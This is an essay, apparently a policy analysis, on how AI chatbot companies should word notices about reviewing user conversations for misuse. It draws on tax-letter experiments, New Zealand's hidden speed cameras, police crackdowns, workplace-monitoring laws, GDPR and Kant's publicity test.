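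In the working-paper version of their study, Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) also found weaker effects after two months, although the difference was not significant once they controlled for other features of the experiments. They found signs that researchers had selectively reported positive and statistically significant results, so the true effects are probably smaller.

*Location Matters* (Dong, Satyadini and Sinning, 2025) reports an experiment with 12,000 small Indonesian businesses. Letters threatening enforcement raised about $30 in extra tax revenue for every dollar spent on them, but they backfired when sent to already compliant businesses near big-city tax offices.

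Perhaps the owners resented the threat, or had previously thought the tax office was even stricter. The second possibility matters for chatbots, because a user who assumes that staff read everything may become less careful after an accurate notice explains that staff read only flagged conversations.

### Hidden cameras on public roads

New Zealand's police introduced visible speed cameras in late 1993. Their operating policy allowed cameras only on signposted stretches of road, according to the Controller and Auditor-General's *Bringing Down the Road Toll* (2002). In mid-1997, the police began hiding cameras on roads with a 100 km/h limit in one of the country's four police regions.

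Keall, Povey and Frith (2001), in *The relative effectiveness of a hidden versus a visible speed camera programme*, compared a region in its first year of using hidden speed cameras with the rest of the country. Visible cameras reduced speeds and crashes mainly near the cameras, while the hidden cameras and the publicity about them affected speeds and crashes on all roads. Crashes on the region's open roads fell by an estimated 11 percent relative to the rest of the country.

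The police publicised the hidden cameras and kept them within the signposted areas, so this was not a test of fully secret monitoring. Drivers knew about the programme but could not tell whether a camera was there at a given moment. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be to announce that it reviews conversations without saying which ones.

We also cannot tell whether hiding the cameras caused the improvement. The police issued about four times as many speeding tickets as before, so many more drivers learned about the enforcement by being fined. Publicity may also have slowed people down, as it seems to have done in the earlier study of signs without cameras.

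Other evidence gives hidden cameras no clear advantage. The College of Policing's *Speed cameras* cites a meta-analysis that found no evidence of a difference between hidden and visible cameras in their effect on speeding or collisions. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Speed Limit Enforcement* gives estimates of how crashes respond to extra enforcement. If x is the amount of enforcement, the crash rate is proportional to

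x^(−0.0461) in Victoria, Australia, where police use hidden mobile cameras

x^(−0.1054) in Queensland and Ireland, where cameras are visible

Doubling enforcement would therefore cut crashes by about 3 percent in Victoria and 7 percent in Queensland and Ireland. These places differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that visible enforcement works better than hidden enforcement, but it does make it hard to argue the opposite from New Zealand alone.

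### Short crackdowns

Secrecy about timing may help more than secrecy about whether monitoring exists. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman argued this in 1990, after reviewing 18 police crackdowns. Fifteen appeared to deter offenders at first. The effect often faded during the crackdown, but in some cases it continued after the police had left. Sherman proposed that police run short crackdowns and move them unpredictably between places or kinds of crime, so that offenders would keep overestimating the risk for a while after each one ended.

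An AI company could similarly rotate its reviewers among kinds of misuse. Suppose they have time to examine only one of six kinds closely each month. If people stay cautious for a month after a crackdown ends, the rotation would deter each kind for two months in every six instead of one.

This depends on people noticing the crackdown. Chatbot users can't see enforcement the way people on a street can see a police car, so the company would have to publicise some of its bans afterwards or tell banned users why it had acted. Sherman's proposal was also a hypothesis drawn from case studies, in which crime may have fallen for other reasons. And a company can't ignore threats of murder until the rotation reaches them, so it could rotate only the extra attention it gives to less urgent misuse.

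### How much a notice should say

If a notice tells users that software checks conversations, that staff may read them, and that misuse can lead to a ban or a police report, they have several reasons to think misuse is risky but learn little about how to avoid detection. Describing what triggers a review would make detection easier to avoid. For example, if a company said that it flags anyone who asks about tracking software three times in a day, a man who wants to spy on his former partner could avoid being flagged by asking only twice.

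Telling people exactly what is being checked can lead them to shift their misreporting elsewhere. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examined what happened when Ecuador's government told firms about specific gaps between the revenue they had reported and what other records showed. Most firms did not respond. Those that did raised their reported revenue to match the government's figure, but they also raised their reported costs, which the government could not check, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue.

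A company can still tell users exactly what it bans people for, such as using its service to stalk others, without revealing which words its software looks for.

It is harder to decide what to tell users about how often staff review conversations. The true rate may be so low that disclosing it makes users less worried about being caught, while an exaggerated rate deters them only until they learn it is false.

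Suppose a company implies that it reviews one in four harmful requests and bans the senders, but the true rate is one in 200. A fraudster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the claim is true and a 20 percent chance that the rate is one in 200, so he puts his risk on the first request at 20 percent. If he sends ten requests and nothing happens, he should now think there is a 19 percent chance that the claim is true, because if it were true, he would have had about a 94 percent chance of being caught by then. His perceived risk on the next request falls to about 5 percent.

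He may become even more confident if he shares his experience with others. The exaggerated threat would work better on someone who makes only one attempt and so can't test it. But one experienced user can tell thousands of beginners that it is empty.

Weak enforcement can make people less compliant. In a laboratory experiment on taxes, Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied how much undeclared income an audit uncovered. Effective audits made people more honest afterwards, while ineffective ones made them less honest. Similarly, a user who hears nothing after a reviewer sees his suspicious conversation may conclude that he can get away with misuse, if he finds out about the review.

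A company can avoid the problem by describing the checks that apply to everyone. It can truthfully say "Software checks every message, and staff review some of them" even if staff review only one conversation in 10,000, and this wording doesn't encourage users to work out their odds of human review. Exaggerating the amount of human review could break consumer-protection laws against deceptive claims.

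### What the law already requires

Completely secret monitoring is rarely lawful in Europe. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that collects personal data from someone to tell them why it is using the data, on what legal basis, who will receive it, and how long the company will keep it or how it will decide that. The company has to explain this in clear and plain language when it collects the data. The GDPR allows national laws to restrict these duties for purposes such as preventing crime, but a company can't exempt itself.

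Several US states require employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring. New York employers must post a notice where staff can see it and give new employees a written notice to acknowledge. Delaware lets employers choose between a notice that employees acknowledge once and an electronic notice each day they use the employer's email or internet access. A daily notice is harder to miss, but people probably stop reading it sooner.

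Connecticut also requires written notice, but an employer can monitor without it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law and that monitoring may produce evidence. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar exception in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket that suspected theft had told its staff about visible cameras but not about others hidden above the tills. The court found that Spain had not violated the workers' right to privacy by allowing this, partly because the suspicion was serious and the filming lasted only ten days.

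These American workplace laws don't cover someone using a chatbot at home, though California requires many businesses to tell consumers what personal information they collect and why. The large AI companies already disclose monitoring somewhere, so their remaining decision is how prominent and specific to make the notice.

### Telling people even if it deters nobody

There is a good case for a prominent notice even if it deters no one. People need to know who might read a conversation before they can decide what to put in it. A woman who fears there is a tracker on her phone might prefer to call a domestic violence helpline, but she can't make that choice sensibly if she thinks her chatbot conversations are private. The chilling effect of a notice is a real drawback, but part of it may come from people making better-informed decisions about whom to trust.

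Disclosure also lets outsiders object. If outsiders don't know that a company sends some conversations to the police, they can't argue that it sends too many or too few. Immanuel Kant proposed a related test in 1795, under which a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if making it public would defeat its purpose. A company that keeps its monitoring secret only because users would leave if they knew would fail that test.

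The strongest argument for withholding detail is that full disclosure would harm people who have no say in it, such as the victim of a stalker who reads about the filter's weak points. Lawful users gain little from knowing how many suspicious messages trigger a review, but one person who works out how to stay below the limit can teach others. The company may also need months to fix a gap that people can exploit within an hour.

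This argument justifies keeping thresholds, search terms and the timing of extra checks secret, but not hiding whether staff read conversations or what can happen afterwards. Kant's test allows that distinction, because a company can openly defend a policy of keeping its detection methods secret. The New Zealand police did much the same when they publicised their use of hidden cameras.

Withholding detail still disadvantages people the software wrongly flags. A novelist can't easily contest a ban if the company won't say what caused it, and the company could use security as an excuse to hide careless work. It could reduce both problems by showing users who appeal the passage that led to the ban, and by letting an independent auditor test the filters and publish how often they are wrong. Some determined users would learn from the appeals how to evade the filters, so the company might have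 to withhold the passage in the most dangerous cases and let the auditor check those decisions instead.
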